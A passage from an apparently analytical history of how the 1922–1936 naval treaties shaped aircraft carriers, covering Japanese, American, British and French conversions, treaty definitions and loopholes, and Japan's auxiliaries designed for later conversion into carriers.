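Japan first chose two battlecruisers for conversion, the *Akagi* and the *Amagi*, but the earthquake of September 1923 wrecked the *Amagi* in the dockyard. Japan replaced it with the *Kaga*, which Haze Gray, a naval reference site, lists as a fast battleship cancelled under the treaty. Accounts that describe both carriers as converted battlecruisers are therefore wrong about the *Kaga*.

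Article IX allowed the change because it covered any two ships that a power would otherwise have scrapped. The earthquake came two weeks after the treaty took effect, when Japan still had almost eighteen months to finish destroying its surplus ships. If it had come two years later, Japan should already have scrapped *Kaga*.

The shipyards kept both hulls largely as they were, with thinner armour on the *Akagi*, and built new structures from the main deck up. Each ship had a two-level hangar and, besides the main flight deck, short decks at the bow so that aircraft could take off directly from the hangar. The short decks proved nearly useless, and Japan removed them and lengthened the main flight decks when it rebuilt the *Kaga* in 1934 and 1935 and the *Akagi* between 1935 and 1938. After that the *Akagi* normally carried 72 aircraft and the *Kaga* 81, with room for about 90 on each.

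The battleship hull was a disadvantage for a carrier. Even with new engines, the *Kaga* reached only 28.3 knots, compared with 31.2 for the *Akagi*. Its armour belt was also 11 inches thick, almost twice as thick as the *Akagi*'s.

The *Kaga* probably broke the treaty after its reconstruction. Haze Gray lists it with ten 8-inch guns and a full-load displacement of 42,541 tons. The treaty allowed ten such guns only on a carrier with a standard displacement of 27,000 tons or less. Standard displacement excludes fuel and reserve feed water. Even if the *Kaga* carried as much fuel as the *Lexington*, whose tanks held about 6,700 tons, it would have displaced almost 36,000 tons without the fuel, and subtracting the feed water would not have brought it close to 27,000. Japan finished the work more than a year before the treaty expired.

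### Conversions in Britain and France

Britain converted two finished ships, the *Courageous* and *Glorious*. It had no pair of half-built hulls like the American ones, though its new battlecruisers were candidates for conversion in principle. The *Courageous* and *Glorious* were fast, lightly armoured vessels from the First World War, each with four 15-inch guns. The navy called them large light cruisers, but their guns made them capital ships under the treaty's definition. MacDonald describes the *Glorious* as a 26,500-ton carrier after conversion, so it did not need the 33,000-ton limit. Its conversion took from 1924 to 1930, even though the ship had already been to sea.

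The *Furious*, a near-sister, had carried a flying-off deck since 1917, and Britain later gave it a full flight deck. The idea of putting aircraft on a big-gun hull therefore predated the treaty by several years.

France finished the *Béarn* on the hull of a Normandie-class battleship. Its speed of 21.5 knots, about 13 knots less than the *Lexington*'s, severely limited what it could do, and it spent most of its useful service in the Second World War ferrying aircraft. The American and Japanese conversions owed much of their success to the hulls they started with. A slow battleship offered little besides space, but a fast battlecruiser already had the engines to keep up with a fleet and to create a strong wind over the deck for take-off and landing.

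### What the large carriers taught

Before 1927 the United States had only one carrier, the *Langley*, converted from a coal ship. Captain Thomas Craven, who helped persuade Congress to pay for it, conceded that it was far too slow for everything the navy needed but thought it could serve as a laboratory (quoted in MacDonald 1962, *Carrier Evolution III*). The *Langley* took part in fleet exercises, including one off California that MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games* describes as valuable experience, but the navy could not use it to learn how a fast carrier with a large air group would fight.

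The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* made those trials possible. In the annual exercise of January 1929, the *Saratoga* left the main fleet with a single cruiser and launched a dawn attack on the Panama Canal. Carriers had mainly scouted for the battleships and spotted the fall of their shells, and the exercise tested using them away from the battleships. Over the next decade the navy tested carrier tactics mainly with these two ships, which helped convince it that large carriers were worth having.

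The navy also learned more ordinary lessons from the converted carriers. The *Saratoga*'s captain asked for an extra lift near the stern of the *Ranger*, because crews had trouble getting landed aircraft below when the deck was full. The navy dropped the idea to save money after even the lowest bid for the *Ranger* came in about $2.2 million over budget.

According to *Carrier Evolution VIII* (MacDonald, 1962), the United States had seven carriers and one smaller escort carrier in commission when it entered the war. Two of the seven were the converted battlecruisers. Japan sent six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor, including the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*.

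Three of the four ships were lost within seven months. The *Lexington* was lost on 8 May 1942 in the Battle of the Coral Sea, the first battle between carriers. American aircraft bombed the *Akagi* and *Kaga* at Midway on 4 June. The *Kaga* sank that day, and the Japanese scuttled the *Akagi* the next. In August the *Saratoga*'s aircraft sank a smaller Japanese carrier, the *Ryūjō*. The *Saratoga* survived the war, and the United States sank it in a nuclear test in 1946.

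### Whether the treaty promoted the carrier

During the Cold War, Hedley Bull, a political scientist at Oxford, argued that the naval treaties' limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines, and warned that a treaty confined to long-range nuclear missiles could have a similar effect on other weapons. A U.S. Navy history page makes the narrower claim that the 1922 treaty encouraged navies to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped, an effect it calls "perhaps unintended". The negotiators certainly intended the conversions, since Article IX provides for them, but they may not have foreseen how important the ships would become.

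There is also good evidence that navies would have built carriers without the treaty. Before it, the British had experimented with the *Furious*, and the American navy was designing large carriers. The USS Midway Museum's *The Lexington and Saratoga* credits the success of the *Langley* with creating demand for more capable carriers. In October 1925, two years before either converted ship entered service, Admiral William Sims wrote that "the fast carrier is the capital ship of the future". Sims had helped develop the modern battleship and had been slow to support naval aviation, so his view suggests that opinion had already moved far toward carriers.

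In his history, MacDonald puts more weight on the treaty as a restraint and stresses that the American carrier programme faced tonnage limits from the beginning. The sizes of the *Ranger* and the *Wasp* support this. For most of this period, however, the United States was not close to its limit. According to *Time*, the navy secretary, Curtis Wilbur, requested five carriers as part of a $725 million programme. Congress authorised only one, in February 1929. The next two had to wait until 1933, when the navy turned to public-works funds. At the start of that year the United States had built or authorised 79,800 tons of carriers, leaving 55,200 tons, or 41 per cent of its allowance, unused.

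Congress's reluctance to pay for carriers is the best reason to think that the treaty helped the navy get them. Congress would not pay for a second 13,800-ton carrier in 1929, so it was unlikely to have bought two new carriers of more than twice that size in 1922, at $27.1 million each, while also paying for six battlecruisers. The treaty cancelled the battlecruisers and gave the navy an argument for converting two of them into carriers. The $6.7 million already spent on each hull was less than a quarter of the estimated cost of the finished carrier. Congress still had to pay the rest, so the treaty did more than redirect ships already paid for.

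The argument is weaker for the other navies. Britain had begun converting big-gun ships into carriers during the First World War, and France got little from the *Béarn*. Japan gained two large carriers, but the treaty limited its carriers to 81,000 tons in total. By the 1930s Japan had good reason to look for carriers that would not count toward that limit.

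## Size limits, definitions and exempt ships

In the 1920s, Japan planned an aircraft carrier too small to count as one under the 1922 treaty. The treaty limited carriers but defined them as ships of more than 10,000 tons, and the *Ryūjō*, as first designed, would displace only about 8,000. Wherever a treaty uses a number to define a class of ship, a navy can gain by building just below it, and an AI developer could likewise gain by training a system just below a limit on computation. The powers rewrote the definition of a carrier in 1930 and again in 1936. They also had to decide which small warships and supply ships to leave out of the count.

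### A carrier that was not a carrier

The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States defines an aircraft carrier as a ship displacing more than 10,000 tons, designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft, and built so that aircraft could both take off from it and land on it. A 9,900-ton ship with a full flight deck was too small to meet this definition. It was legally an ordinary warship, and the treaty did not cap the total tonnage of ordinary warships. Ten such ships would have given Japan 99,000 tons of carriers on top of its allowance of 81,000.

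The negotiators could have known that small carriers were possible. A Japanese yard launched the *Hōshō*, a carrier of 7,470 tons, on 13 November 1921, the day after the Washington conference opened. But it was designed for only 15 aircraft, and in 1922 few people could have predicted how useful a ship of that size would become.

### The *Ryūjō*

The *Ryūjō* belonged to Japan's 1927 building programme, according to Navypedia, a reference site on warships. The original design had a single hangar for 24 aircraft and no armour. Mitsubishi laid the keel at Yokohama on 26 November 1929.

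Accounts differ on why Japan wanted such a small ship. History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)* says the navy meant it to be too small to count towards the national total, while Haze Gray says Japan was trying to use up its remaining tonnage. The first explanation fits the numbers better. Even if the *Akagi* and *Kaga* had each counted at the maximum of 33,000 tons, Japan would still have had 15,000 tons available, and an 8,000-ton ship would have left almost half of that unused.

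Japan lost this advantage in April 1930, five months after work on the *Ryūjō* began. Article 3 of the London treaty dropped the size test, so Japan had to count the ship against its total.

Before the launch in April 1931, the Japanese navy doubled the number of aircraft the ship had to carry, to 48. The builders put a second hangar on top of the first without enlarging the hull, which raised the ship's side amidships from about 15 feet above the water to about 49. According to History of War, the navy had decided 24 aircraft were too few to be effective. The new definition may have contributed, because the ship now counted against Japan's limited carrier tonnage, which gave the navy more reason to make it effective.

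The *Ryūjō* was dangerously top-heavy and could operate only 37 of its 48 aircraft at a time. In March 1934, ten months after it entered service, a top-heavy Japanese torpedo boat, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in heavy weather, and the navy checked the stability of its whole fleet. It sent the *Ryūjō* back to the dockyard for bulges, ballast and a stronger keel, and removed two of its six twin 5-inch gun mountings. In September 1935 a typhoon damaged the ship's bridge and flight deck and flooded its hangar, and the navy had to rebuild the bow.

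By 1936 the *Ryūjō* had a standard displacement of about 10,400 tons, so it would have been a carrier even under the 1922 definition. Navypedia puts its true displacement near 10,000 tons from the start, against a declared 8,000. A carrier that displaced only 8,000 tons would have had to be much weaker, so the old definition had exempted less than it seemed to. It was still a mistake to leave the exemption in place for eight years, since nothing in the treaty stopped Japan from building several carriers with a true displacement of 9,900 tons.

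### What Japan had left

The new definition also covered the *Hōshō*, which Japan could replace at any time because it counted as experimental. How much new carrier tonnage Japan could build therefore depended on whether it kept the *Hōshō* and how honestly it reported the tonnage of its other carriers.

The table gives two calculations. The first counts the *Akagi* and *Kaga* at 27,000 tons each, the normal maximum for a carrier, and the *Ryūjō* at its planned weight. The second counts the *Akagi* and *Kaga* at 30,000 tons each and uses Navypedia's estimate for the *Ryūjō*. The 30,000-ton figure is based on Naval Aviation News, the US Navy's aviation magazine, which gives the *Akagi* a standard displacement of more than 30,000 tons when completed.

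| | Lower weights (tons) | Higher weights (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's allowance | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| *Akagi* and *Kaga* | 54,000 | 60,000 |
| *Ryūjō* | 7,900 | 10,000 |
| Left if Japan retired the *Hōshō* | 19,100 | 11,000 |
| Left if Japan kept the *Hōshō* | 11,630 | 3,530 |

By giving up the *Hōshō*, Japan could have built two new carriers of about 9,500 tons each on the lower weights, or one on the higher weights. The reason to understate the weights of the two large conversions was that every ton taken off an old carrier became available for a new one. Japan had no need to understate them to meet the limit for a single ship, since each could legally have weighed up to 33,000 tons.

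The next two carriers Japan built, the *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*, came to about 15,900 and 17,300 tons, or 33,200 together. That was 14,100 tons more than the most generous figure in the table. Japan laid the *Sōryū*'s keel in November 1934, less than six weeks before giving notice that it would leave the treaty, and the *Hiryū*'s in July 1936, almost six months before the limits lapsed. Both ships entered service after the limits had lapsed. The 1922 text does not make clear whether an unfinished carrier counted towards the total, whereas the 1930 limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines applied expressly to "completed tonnage". Japan could therefore argue that it had never exceeded its allowance, though it was building ships it could not have kept if the treaty had continued.

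### Cruisers with flight decks

Article 3 kept the requirement that a carrier exist exclusively to carry aircraft, so a warship with both a flight deck and a cruiser's guns was still not a carrier. The treaty text on NavWeaps expressly provides that adding a landing or take-off deck to a capital ship, cruiser or destroyer does not make it a carrier. Capital ships in existence on 1 April 1930 could not have a landing deck.

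The United States, Britain and Japan could each fit landing decks to cruisers making up no more than a quarter of their permitted cruiser tonnage. That came to 80,875 tons for the United States, 84,750 for the British Commonwealth and about 52,200 for Japan. In each case this equalled at least 59 per cent of the country's carrier allowance, but every flight-deck cruiser still counted against the cruiser limit. To have eight of them at 10,000 tons each, the United States would have had to give up eight ordinary cruisers, whereas a carrier just below the old 10,000-ton line had not counted against any tonnage limit.

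Article 4 dealt with the opposite trick, passing off a heavy cruiser as a carrier. The 1922 rules let a carrier have up to ten 8-inch guns, which was a heavy cruiser's armament. Once the 1930 treaty had capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, a navy might have been tempted to build an extra one, give it a flight deck and count it toward its carrier total. Article 4 prevented this by barring carriers of 10,000 tons or less from having guns above 6.1 inches.

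None of the three navies completed a flight-deck cruiser under the treaty. According to Haze Gray, the *Sōryū* began as a Japanese design for one, intended to get around the limits, and became a full carrier when the treaties were "abrogated". That word must refer to Japan's decision to leave, because the yard launched the *Sōryū* in December 1935, a year before the limits expired. The finished ship still had cruiser engines and a long, narrow hull, and reached 34.5 knots.

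### The ships that nobody counted

Article 8 of the 1930 treaty exempted three groups of ships from limitation. Surface warships of up to 600 tons were exempt whatever their speed or weapons. Those between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt if they had none of four listed features. Auxiliaries, including troop transports, were exempt at any size if they had none of nine listed features. The table follows the official text in the National Library of New Zealand. NavWeaps's transcription separates the last two of the nine features from the rest, which makes them look like further kinds of exempt ship instead of features an exempt ship could not have.

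| Feature that ended the exemption | Warships of 600 to 2,000 tons | Auxiliaries of any size |
|---|---|---|
| A gun above 6.1 inches | yes | yes |
| More than four guns above 3 inches | yes | yes |
| Equipment to launch torpedoes | yes | yes |
| A designed speed above 20 knots | yes | yes |
| Armour plate | no | yes |
| Equipment to launch mines | no | yes |
| Equipment to receive aircraft from the air | no | yes |
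| More aircraft launchers than one on the centre line, or two, one on each side | no | yes |
| If it could launch aircraft, a design for operating more than three at sea | no | yes |

The 1922 treaty identified auxiliaries almost entirely by their purpose. The 1930 rules kept that test but added features that an officer could look for from a quay, such as torpedo tubes and aircraft launchers. They also covered the speed a ship was designed to reach, which was harder to see and easier to misstate than the number of guns on deck.

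A power also did not have to report the details of a ship exempt under Article 8, although it had to send the others the dimensions and largest gun of each new cruiser, destroyer or submarine within a month of laying the keel. Rivals therefore got no official figures for ships whose exemption depended on staying under a size or speed limit.

The conditions for warships of 600 to 2,000 tons were strict enough to make most abuse pointless. A navy could build a 2,000-ton gunboat with four 6-inch guns to patrol a colony or a river, but at 20 knots and without torpedoes, it could not keep up with a fleet or do much damage to one.

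The 600-ton limit was more tempting because it came with no restriction on speed or torpedoes. A boat just below it could do some of a destroyer's work without counting as a destroyer. Fifty of them would have totalled 30,000 tons, or 28 per cent of Japan's destroyer allowance. The obvious way to exploit the rule was to load a small hull with as many weapons as it would hold, but this could make the ship unstable. A navy might explain away a false declaration to another government, but it could not do the same with instability at sea. The *Tomozuru*, a small, top-heavy warship, capsized in bad weather.

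### Ships that fitted no category

Some existing ships fell outside these limits. The treaty listed 57 of them as "special vessels", which their owners could keep without counting their tonnage. They totalled about 243,000 tons, almost half of it in American and British depot ships, transports, minelayers and similar vessels.

Many of the French and Italian entries were close to the 600-ton limit. France listed three despatch vessels (small ships for patrol and carrying messages) of 604 tons and twelve of 644. Italy listed two monitors, slow vessels with heavy guns for bombarding the coast, of 605 tons each. Both countries had these ships before the negotiators set the limit, so the ships were not attempts to evade the treaty. The limit was arbitrary in that it divided a group of similar ships.

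The list exempted only the ships named on it. If a power built another ship for the same purpose, it had to count the new ship in a fighting category unless it met the conditions of Article 8. Japan obtained one exception, allowing it to replace two old minelayers with new ones of up to 5,000 tons and 20 knots.

### The definitions of 1936

The London treaty of 1936 set no national totals, so a ship that counted as a carrier no longer used up part of a country's allowance. The country still had to keep the ship within the limits for a single ship and announce it in advance.

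The new definition of a carrier, also printed in the National Library of New Zealand, replaced "specific and exclusive" purpose with ships "designed or adapted primarily" for carrying and operating aircraft at sea. Carrying a few guns or having been built as another type of ship could no longer exclude a ship from the category. The definition now also covered ships that operated aircraft without a flight deck, such as seaplane carriers. But the new test was vaguer, because two officers who agreed on a ship's displacement could still disagree about its primary purpose.

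The rules for auxiliaries became much looser, as the text on NavWeaps shows.

| Rule for auxiliaries | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum designed speed | 20 knots | 28 knots |
| Guns above 3 inches | four | eight |
| Equipment to launch mines | forbidden | allowed |
| Equipment to receive aircraft from the air | forbidden | allowed, unless operating aircraft was the ship's primary purpose |
| Aircraft operated at sea | three, if it could launch them | no fixed number |

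Higher speeds made sense for ships that had to keep up with a modern fleet, but 28 knots was almost exactly the speed of the rebuilt *Kaga*, so an auxiliary could now legally have the engines of a front-line carrier.

In return, the parties had to disclose much more. Each had to give the others a list of its auxiliaries and minor war vessels, with their dimensions, speed, guns and intended service, and update it every January. A party also had to report, four months before starting work, any alteration that would move a completed ship into one of the main fighting categories, and state what the ship would become. This was the first rule in the three treaties to require advance notice of a conversion as such. The exemption for small, fast warships also shrank. A torpedo boat of more than 100 tons now belonged to the same category as a destroyer, and a party had to announce it before laying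 the keel.

The 1936 negotiators also found a way to discourage ships built close to a size limit. The 1930 treaty had set quotas within categories, such as the one for flight-deck cruisers and another that kept destroyers above 1,500 tons to 16 per cent of destroyer tonnage. The 1936 treaty left a gap between categories. Until 1943 no party could lay down a cruiser above 8,000 tons or a capital ship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons. With no new gun-armed warships between those sizes, an observer who misjudged a hull by a thousand tons would still usually put it in the right class. A party could return to 10,000-ton cruisers if another country's naval construction threatened its security.

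### The price of agreement

A treaty without exemptions would have been very hard to write. Judged by size alone, four American tenders and Britain's 15,000-ton submarine depot ship *Medway* would have been capital ships. Japan's list of special vessels included five old cruisers totalling 43,690 tons. Counting them would have taken up 21 per cent of Japan's cruiser allowance, when it was already accepting less cruiser tonnage than Britain or the United States. Exempting such ships put the other powers at little disadvantage, and Japan agreed to dispose of the five once it had replaced three newer cruisers.

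The exemptions did more harm where an exempt ship could do the same job as a limited one. The 1922 definition of a carrier left this gap, but Japan completed only the *Ryūjō* under it before the powers corrected the mistake. The exemption for auxiliaries was harder to correct, because under the 1930 treaty it depended on what a navy had designed and fitted, not what it might add later. A tender lost its exemption if it had equipment to receive aircraft, but not if its hull was strong enough to take a flight deck, and Japan was soon building tenders with that conversion in mind.

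## Japanese naval auxiliaries designed to become carriers

Between 1933 and 1936 Japan laid the keels of five naval auxiliaries designed for later conversion into aircraft carriers. The *Taigei*, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki* were submarine depot ships, which supplied and repaired submarines away from port. The *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* were seaplane tenders. Historians use the name "shadow carriers" for such ships and for some Japanese liners. All five became carriers, but only one was ready to fight in December 1941.

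As carriers, the five ships together displaced roughly 60,000 tons, three-quarters of the 81,000 tons that the treaties allowed Japan for carriers in total. They had room for 151 aircraft, almost exactly as many as the *Akagi* and *Kaga* normally carried between them.

The United States had already converted an auxiliary, a coal ship that became the carrier *Langley*. The ship's builders had not planned for a flight deck, so the carrier was as slow as a coal ship. Japan could avoid this problem by choosing the hull and engines with the conversion in mind.

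The table also includes the *Mizuho* and *Nisshin*, two seaplane tenders of related design that never became carriers. It lists each ship's speed and aircraft in its final role.

| Ship | Laid down | Completed in first role | Conversion | Speed (knots) | Aircraft | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taigei*, later *Ryūhō* | April 1933 | March 1934 | December 1941 to November 1942 | 26.5 | 31 | Wrecked by bombs at Kure, March 1945 |
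| *Tsurugizaki*, later *Shōhō* | December 1934 | January 1939 | early 1941 to the following winter | 28 | 30 | Sunk in the Coral Sea, May 1942 |
| *Takasaki*, later *Zuihō* | June 1935 | never | finished December 1940 | 28 | 30 | Sunk off the Philippines, October 1944 |
| *Chitose* | November 1934 | July 1938 | January 1943 to January 1944 | 28.9 | 30 | Sunk off the Philippines, October 1944 |
| *Chiyoda* | December 1936 | December 1938 | January to December 1943 | 28.9 | 30 | Sunk off the Philippines, October 1944 |
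| *Mizuho* | May 1937 | February 1939 | none | 22 | 24 seaplanes | Sunk by a submarine, May 1942 |
| *Nisshin* | November 1938 | February 1942 | none | 28 | 12 seaplanes | Sunk July 1943 |

### What the designers built in

A flight deck needs a long hull, and a finished hull is hard to lengthen. The five carriers ended up with flight decks of about 590 to 607 feet, on hulls between 632 and 708 feet long. The US Division of Naval Intelligence's recognition sheet *Submarine Tenders* (1943) lists the *Taigei* as 647 feet long at the waterline and 59 feet wide, with a draught of 17 feet and a displacement of 10,000 tons. Those figures give a hull-fullness coefficient of 0.54. Slow cargo ships are usually above 0.7, so a naval architect could have seen that the *Taigei* had the hull of a fast ship, whatever its engines. Japan did not have to report these dimensions for an exempt auxiliary.

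Two of the seaplane tenders, the *Mizuho* and the *Chitose*, each carried 24 seaplanes, but the *Chitose* had nearly four times the engine power. The *Mizuho* made 22 knots with 15,200 horsepower, and the *Chitose* made 29 knots with 56,800. The extra speed was of some use to a tender that accompanied the fleet, but a carrier needed it far more.

The designers of the *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* planned for changes above the waterline, so that the same basic ship could serve as an oiler, a tender or a carrier. To convert them to carriers, the yards removed the superstructure down to the main deck, built a hangar on top and laid a flight deck over it. They put the bridge at the front of the hangar, under the flight deck, and led the boiler exhaust out through the starboard side. In the *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki*, the builders enlarged an existing seaplane hangar to about 407 feet by 59, and two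 aircraft lifts served it.

Yards could make smaller changes much faster. In May and June 1940, workers at Kure took a month to remove space for half the *Chiyoda*'s seaplanes and make room for 12 midget submarines.

### Whether the ships met the treaty

The *Taigei* was the only one of these ships that Japan completed while the treaty limits applied. Navypedia dates its completion to March 1935, a year later than other accounts, but the limits were in force on both dates. The next table compares the *Taigei* with the main conditions the 1930 treaty set for exempt auxiliaries, and shows how far the *Chitose* exceeded them after the limits expired.

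| Condition for exemption | *Taigei* | *Chitose* in 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| At most four guns above 3 inches | four | four |
| Designed speed of at most 20 knots | 20 | 29 |
| At most one aircraft launcher on the centre line, or one on each side | two | four |
| If it could launch aircraft, at most three operated at sea | three | 24 |
| No equipment to receive aircraft from the air | none | none |

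On paper the *Taigei* was exactly at the treaty limits for guns, speed and aircraft, which suggests that its designers worked from the treaty text. Neither ship broke the rule against receiving aircraft "from the air", because seaplanes landed on the water and a crane lifted them aboard.

The *Taigei*'s speed is the one doubtful entry. Navypedia lists 14,000 horsepower and 20 knots, but other accounts say that its diesel engines produced only half the expected power. If 14,000 was the expected figure, the ship was slower than 20 knots and easily met the condition. If the engines delivered 14,000, the designers had expected 28,000. Power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so they would have been aiming for about 25 knots, and the ship would have failed the condition because the treaty judged speed by design. The American sheet gives a designed power of 13,000 horsepower, which supports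 the first reading, though it may only repeat what Japan had published.

### Whether designing for conversion was legal

A critic of the programme could argue that a ship planned from the start to become a carrier was not really an auxiliary. Article 8 of the 1930 treaty exempted ships above 2,000 tons only if they were "not specifically built as fighting ships", and a hull designed to carry a flight deck was arguably built for fighting.

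The wording mostly favours Japan. The official text in the National Library of New Zealand denies the exemption to ships "designed or fitted" to launch torpedoes or mines, but uses only "fitted" for receiving aircraft. A depot ship with a strong, empty torpedo-tube mounting might therefore lose its exemption because of what its designers intended, while one with a strong, empty upper deck would keep it. The *Taigei* also did not meet the definition of a carrier in Article 3, because it had another job besides carrying aircraft and no aircraft could land on it.

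The Washington treaty restricted preparations for conversion in merchant ships, so its negotiators could have written a similar rule for naval auxiliaries, but they did not. Under the treaty's text, Japan could lawfully build a depot ship that would make a good carrier. Once converted, the ship would have counted against Japan's limit of 81,000 tons of carriers, so the design's advantage while the treaty lasted was that Japan would have a shorter wait for a carrier if it decided to leave.

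### What Japan built after the limits lapsed

When the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936, the *Tsurugizaki*, *Takasaki* and *Chitose* had been launched but not completed. The *Chiyoda*'s keel had been laid 17 days earlier, and work on the *Mizuho* and *Nisshin* had not begun. All the conversions to carriers came later, so none broke a treaty.

The three unfinished hulls are the hardest to judge. Japan laid the keels of the *Chitose* and *Tsurugizaki* within about a month of giving notice in December 1934, and could expect to finish them after the limits expired. In service, the *Tsurugizaki*'s diesels were meant to give about 29 knots. If the plans already called for more than 20 knots when Japan laid the keels, the ships did not qualify for the exemption, and Article 10, as printed by NavWeaps, required Japan to send the other powers the ships' particulars within a month. Japan is less likely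 to have broken the tonnage limits, because those on cruisers, the class that a fast ship with 5-inch guns most resembled, counted only completed ships.

The plans may also have changed. According to one account, the *Chitose* class began with the hull and engines of a 20-knot oiler. If the designers added the turbines only after the treaty had lapsed, Japan did not have to report the change to anyone.

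If Japan had signed the 1936 treaty, the finished *Chitose* would have fallen into the treaty's sub-category for carriers without a flight deck, because the ship was a tender with 24 seaplanes and four catapults.

### Evidence of Japanese intentions

Navypedia reports that Japan converted the *Taigei* under a "confidential mobilisation plan", but gives neither the plan's date nor its terms. The University of Tokyo's *潜水母艦大鯨エンジン設計図* (1935), a single blueprint of the ship's engines, is marked top secret. The navy may have wanted to hide the ship's speed, but navies kept many machinery drawings secret, and the blueprint's title does not mention a flight deck.

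The conversion schedule is better evidence of intent, because the navy expected to convert the *Taigei* in three months, and no yard could have made a carrier out of an ordinary depot ship in that time. The *Takasaki* is further evidence, since Japan stopped work on it soon after its launch in June 1936 and finished it as a carrier without ever using it as a depot ship. But the *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* served for years as tenders, and the navy decided to convert them only after losing four large carriers at Midway. It seems more likely that the navy wanted to keep several options open than that it had firmly decided to build carriers in disguise.

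### Three months planned, eleven months taken

Work on the *Taigei* began at Yokosuka on 20 December 1941 and took more than eleven months, ending on 30 November 1942. MacDonald (1963), in *The End of the 'Bokubokan' in WW II*, blames part of the delay on the American air raid led by Jimmy Doolittle, which hit the ship in the yard on 18 April 1942. The raid cannot explain all of the delay, because the three months had run out on 20 March, four weeks earlier.

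The conversion took so long partly because the yard replaced the troublesome diesels with steam turbines of a type designed for destroyers. The *Tsurugizaki* needed the same change. But the *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* kept their original machinery and still took about eleven months each. Removing the superstructure, widening the hull and building a hangar evidently took a long time even without new engines, at least in wartime yards with other work to do.

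Sources disagree on the dates of the *Chiyoda*'s conversion. History of War's *Chitose Class aircraft carrier* gives 31 October 1943 as the completion date, which would shorten the work to nine and a half months. Navypedia dates the start of the conversion to August 1942, but that may be when the navy ordered it, because the ship was still delivering midget submarines to the Solomon Islands that October.

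Even an eleven-month conversion was quicker than building a new carrier. The *Taihō*, a much larger ship designed as a carrier, took 32 months from keel laying to delivery. But the delay before work started also mattered. The *Chitose* and *Chiyoda*, converted to make up for the losses at Midway, entered the yards seven months after the battle and were ready about a year and a half after it.

The navy waited partly because these ships were already in use, and converting one into a small carrier meant losing a large auxiliary. In 1941 the *Taigei* was the flagship of a submarine squadron in the Marshall Islands. The *Chitose* spent the first months of the war flying seaplanes in support of landings in the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, and the *Chiyoda* carried eight midget submarines on the Midway operation.

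### The faults of the *Ryūhō*

The *Taigei* had been a poor ship long before it became the *Ryūhō*. Yokosuka rushed to launch it seven months after laying the keel because Emperor Hirohito was due to attend. The builders used electric welding, which was faster than riveting but new to them, and parts of the hull warped. Straight after the ceremony, they put the ship back in dry dock and replaced the damaged sections with riveted ones.

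The hull also stood high out of the water on a shallow draught, which made it unstable. The typhoon of September 1935, which also damaged the *Ryūjō*, cracked many of the remaining welds. Water came in through faulty doors, shorted the electrical system and disabled the steering. According to Navypedia, the navy strengthened the hull and fitted bulges in a major reconstruction in 1936 and 1937, which added 500 tons. The ship was not fully fit for service as a depot ship until September 1938, more than four years after the date usually given for its completion.

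Conversion did not fix these problems. MacDonald notes that the structure was still weak when the ship entered the yard. The *Ryūhō* had the same 52,000 horsepower as the *Zuihō*, but the heavier ship was 1.5 knots slower, and its new turbines gave trouble in service. On its first mission, in December 1942, the *Ryūhō* was carrying aircraft to the base at Truk when an American submarine torpedoed it, and it was out of action until early 1943.

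The treaty may have contributed to this, because a ship limited to 20 knots could not openly have a fast carrier's engines, so the *Taigei* was always likely to need new ones. But the navy's decisions to experiment with welding and hurry the launch, which the treaty did not require, caused much of the trouble.

### Five carriers in battle

MacDonald calls the results of Japan's quick conversions "discouraging", and Weapons and Warfare similarly concludes that most of the shadow carriers gave up too much speed, protection or aircraft capacity. The second carrier named *Amagi*, built as a carrier and completed in 1944, had room for 65 aircraft on 18,300 tons, or about 3.6 per thousand tons, compared with about 2.7 for the *Zuihō* and about 2 for the *Ryūhō*. The *Amagi* was also designed for 34 knots, 6 more than the *Zuihō*.

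When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the *Zuihō* was the only one of the five ships operational as a carrier. It stayed in home waters during the attack, then sailed to cover the fleet's return. The *Shōhō* was still fitting out in December 1941. MacDonald dates its completion nearly two years after the *Zuihō*'s, which cannot be right, because American aircraft had already sunk the *Shōhō* by that date.

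The *Shōhō* fought its only battle in the Coral Sea in May 1942, covering an invasion force. Japan was already short of aircraft, and the ship carried only 18, including four obsolete fighters, though it had room for 30. On 7 May two American carriers sent 93 aircraft to attack what their commander believed were two large Japanese carriers. The aircraft found the *Shōhō* instead, hit it with 13 bombs and seven torpedoes, and sank it in less than an hour. The ship's most useful contribution was that it unintentionally diverted the strike from the *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, the two carriers the Americans most wanted to hit.

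The *Zuihō* had the best record. At the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands in October 1942, nine of its fighters attacked an American strike on its way to the Japanese fleet and shot down six aircraft for the loss of four. Two bombs then put its flight deck out of use. The *Ryūhō* mostly ferried aircraft and trained pilots. The one strike it launched in the Battle of the Philippine Sea, in June 1944, hit nothing and lost nearly all its aircraft. On the day American aircraft attacked the Japanese carriers at the Battle of Leyte Gulf that October, the *Ryūhō* was leaving Sasebo with aircraft for Formosa, although MacDonald places it at the battle.

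These failures are weaker evidence against conversion than they may seem, because by 1944 the purpose-built carriers were doing no better. MacDonald finds that no carrier of the *Amagi*'s class played an important part in any battle. Japan could still build carriers but could not train pilots fast enough to use them. The air group shared by the *Chitose*, *Chiyoda* and *Zuihō* reached its full strength of 90 aircraft in May 1944, with crews drawn largely from the two newest classes of graduates. In October the three ships sailed with the *Zuikaku* and two partly converted battleships to lure the American carriers away from the landings in the Philippines. The whole force had 108 aircraft. American ships and aircraft sank all four carriers on 25 October.

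## Subsidised liners before 1922 and the ban on arming merchant ships

Unlike Japan's depot ships and tenders, which belonged to its navy from the start, passenger liners belonged to companies that had to make money from them. These companies had little commercial reason to pay for decks that could bear guns, or for the last few knots of speed. Governments therefore lent them money or made yearly payments, and in return the companies built ships to the navy's requirements and agreed to hand them over in war. Britain made the best-known agreement in 1903 with the Cunard line, for the *Lusitania* and *Mauretania*. The Washington treaty left such agreements legal, because Article XIV restricted only the physical work of preparing a merchant ship for weapons, and did not ban all of that work.

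### The Cunard agreement of 1903

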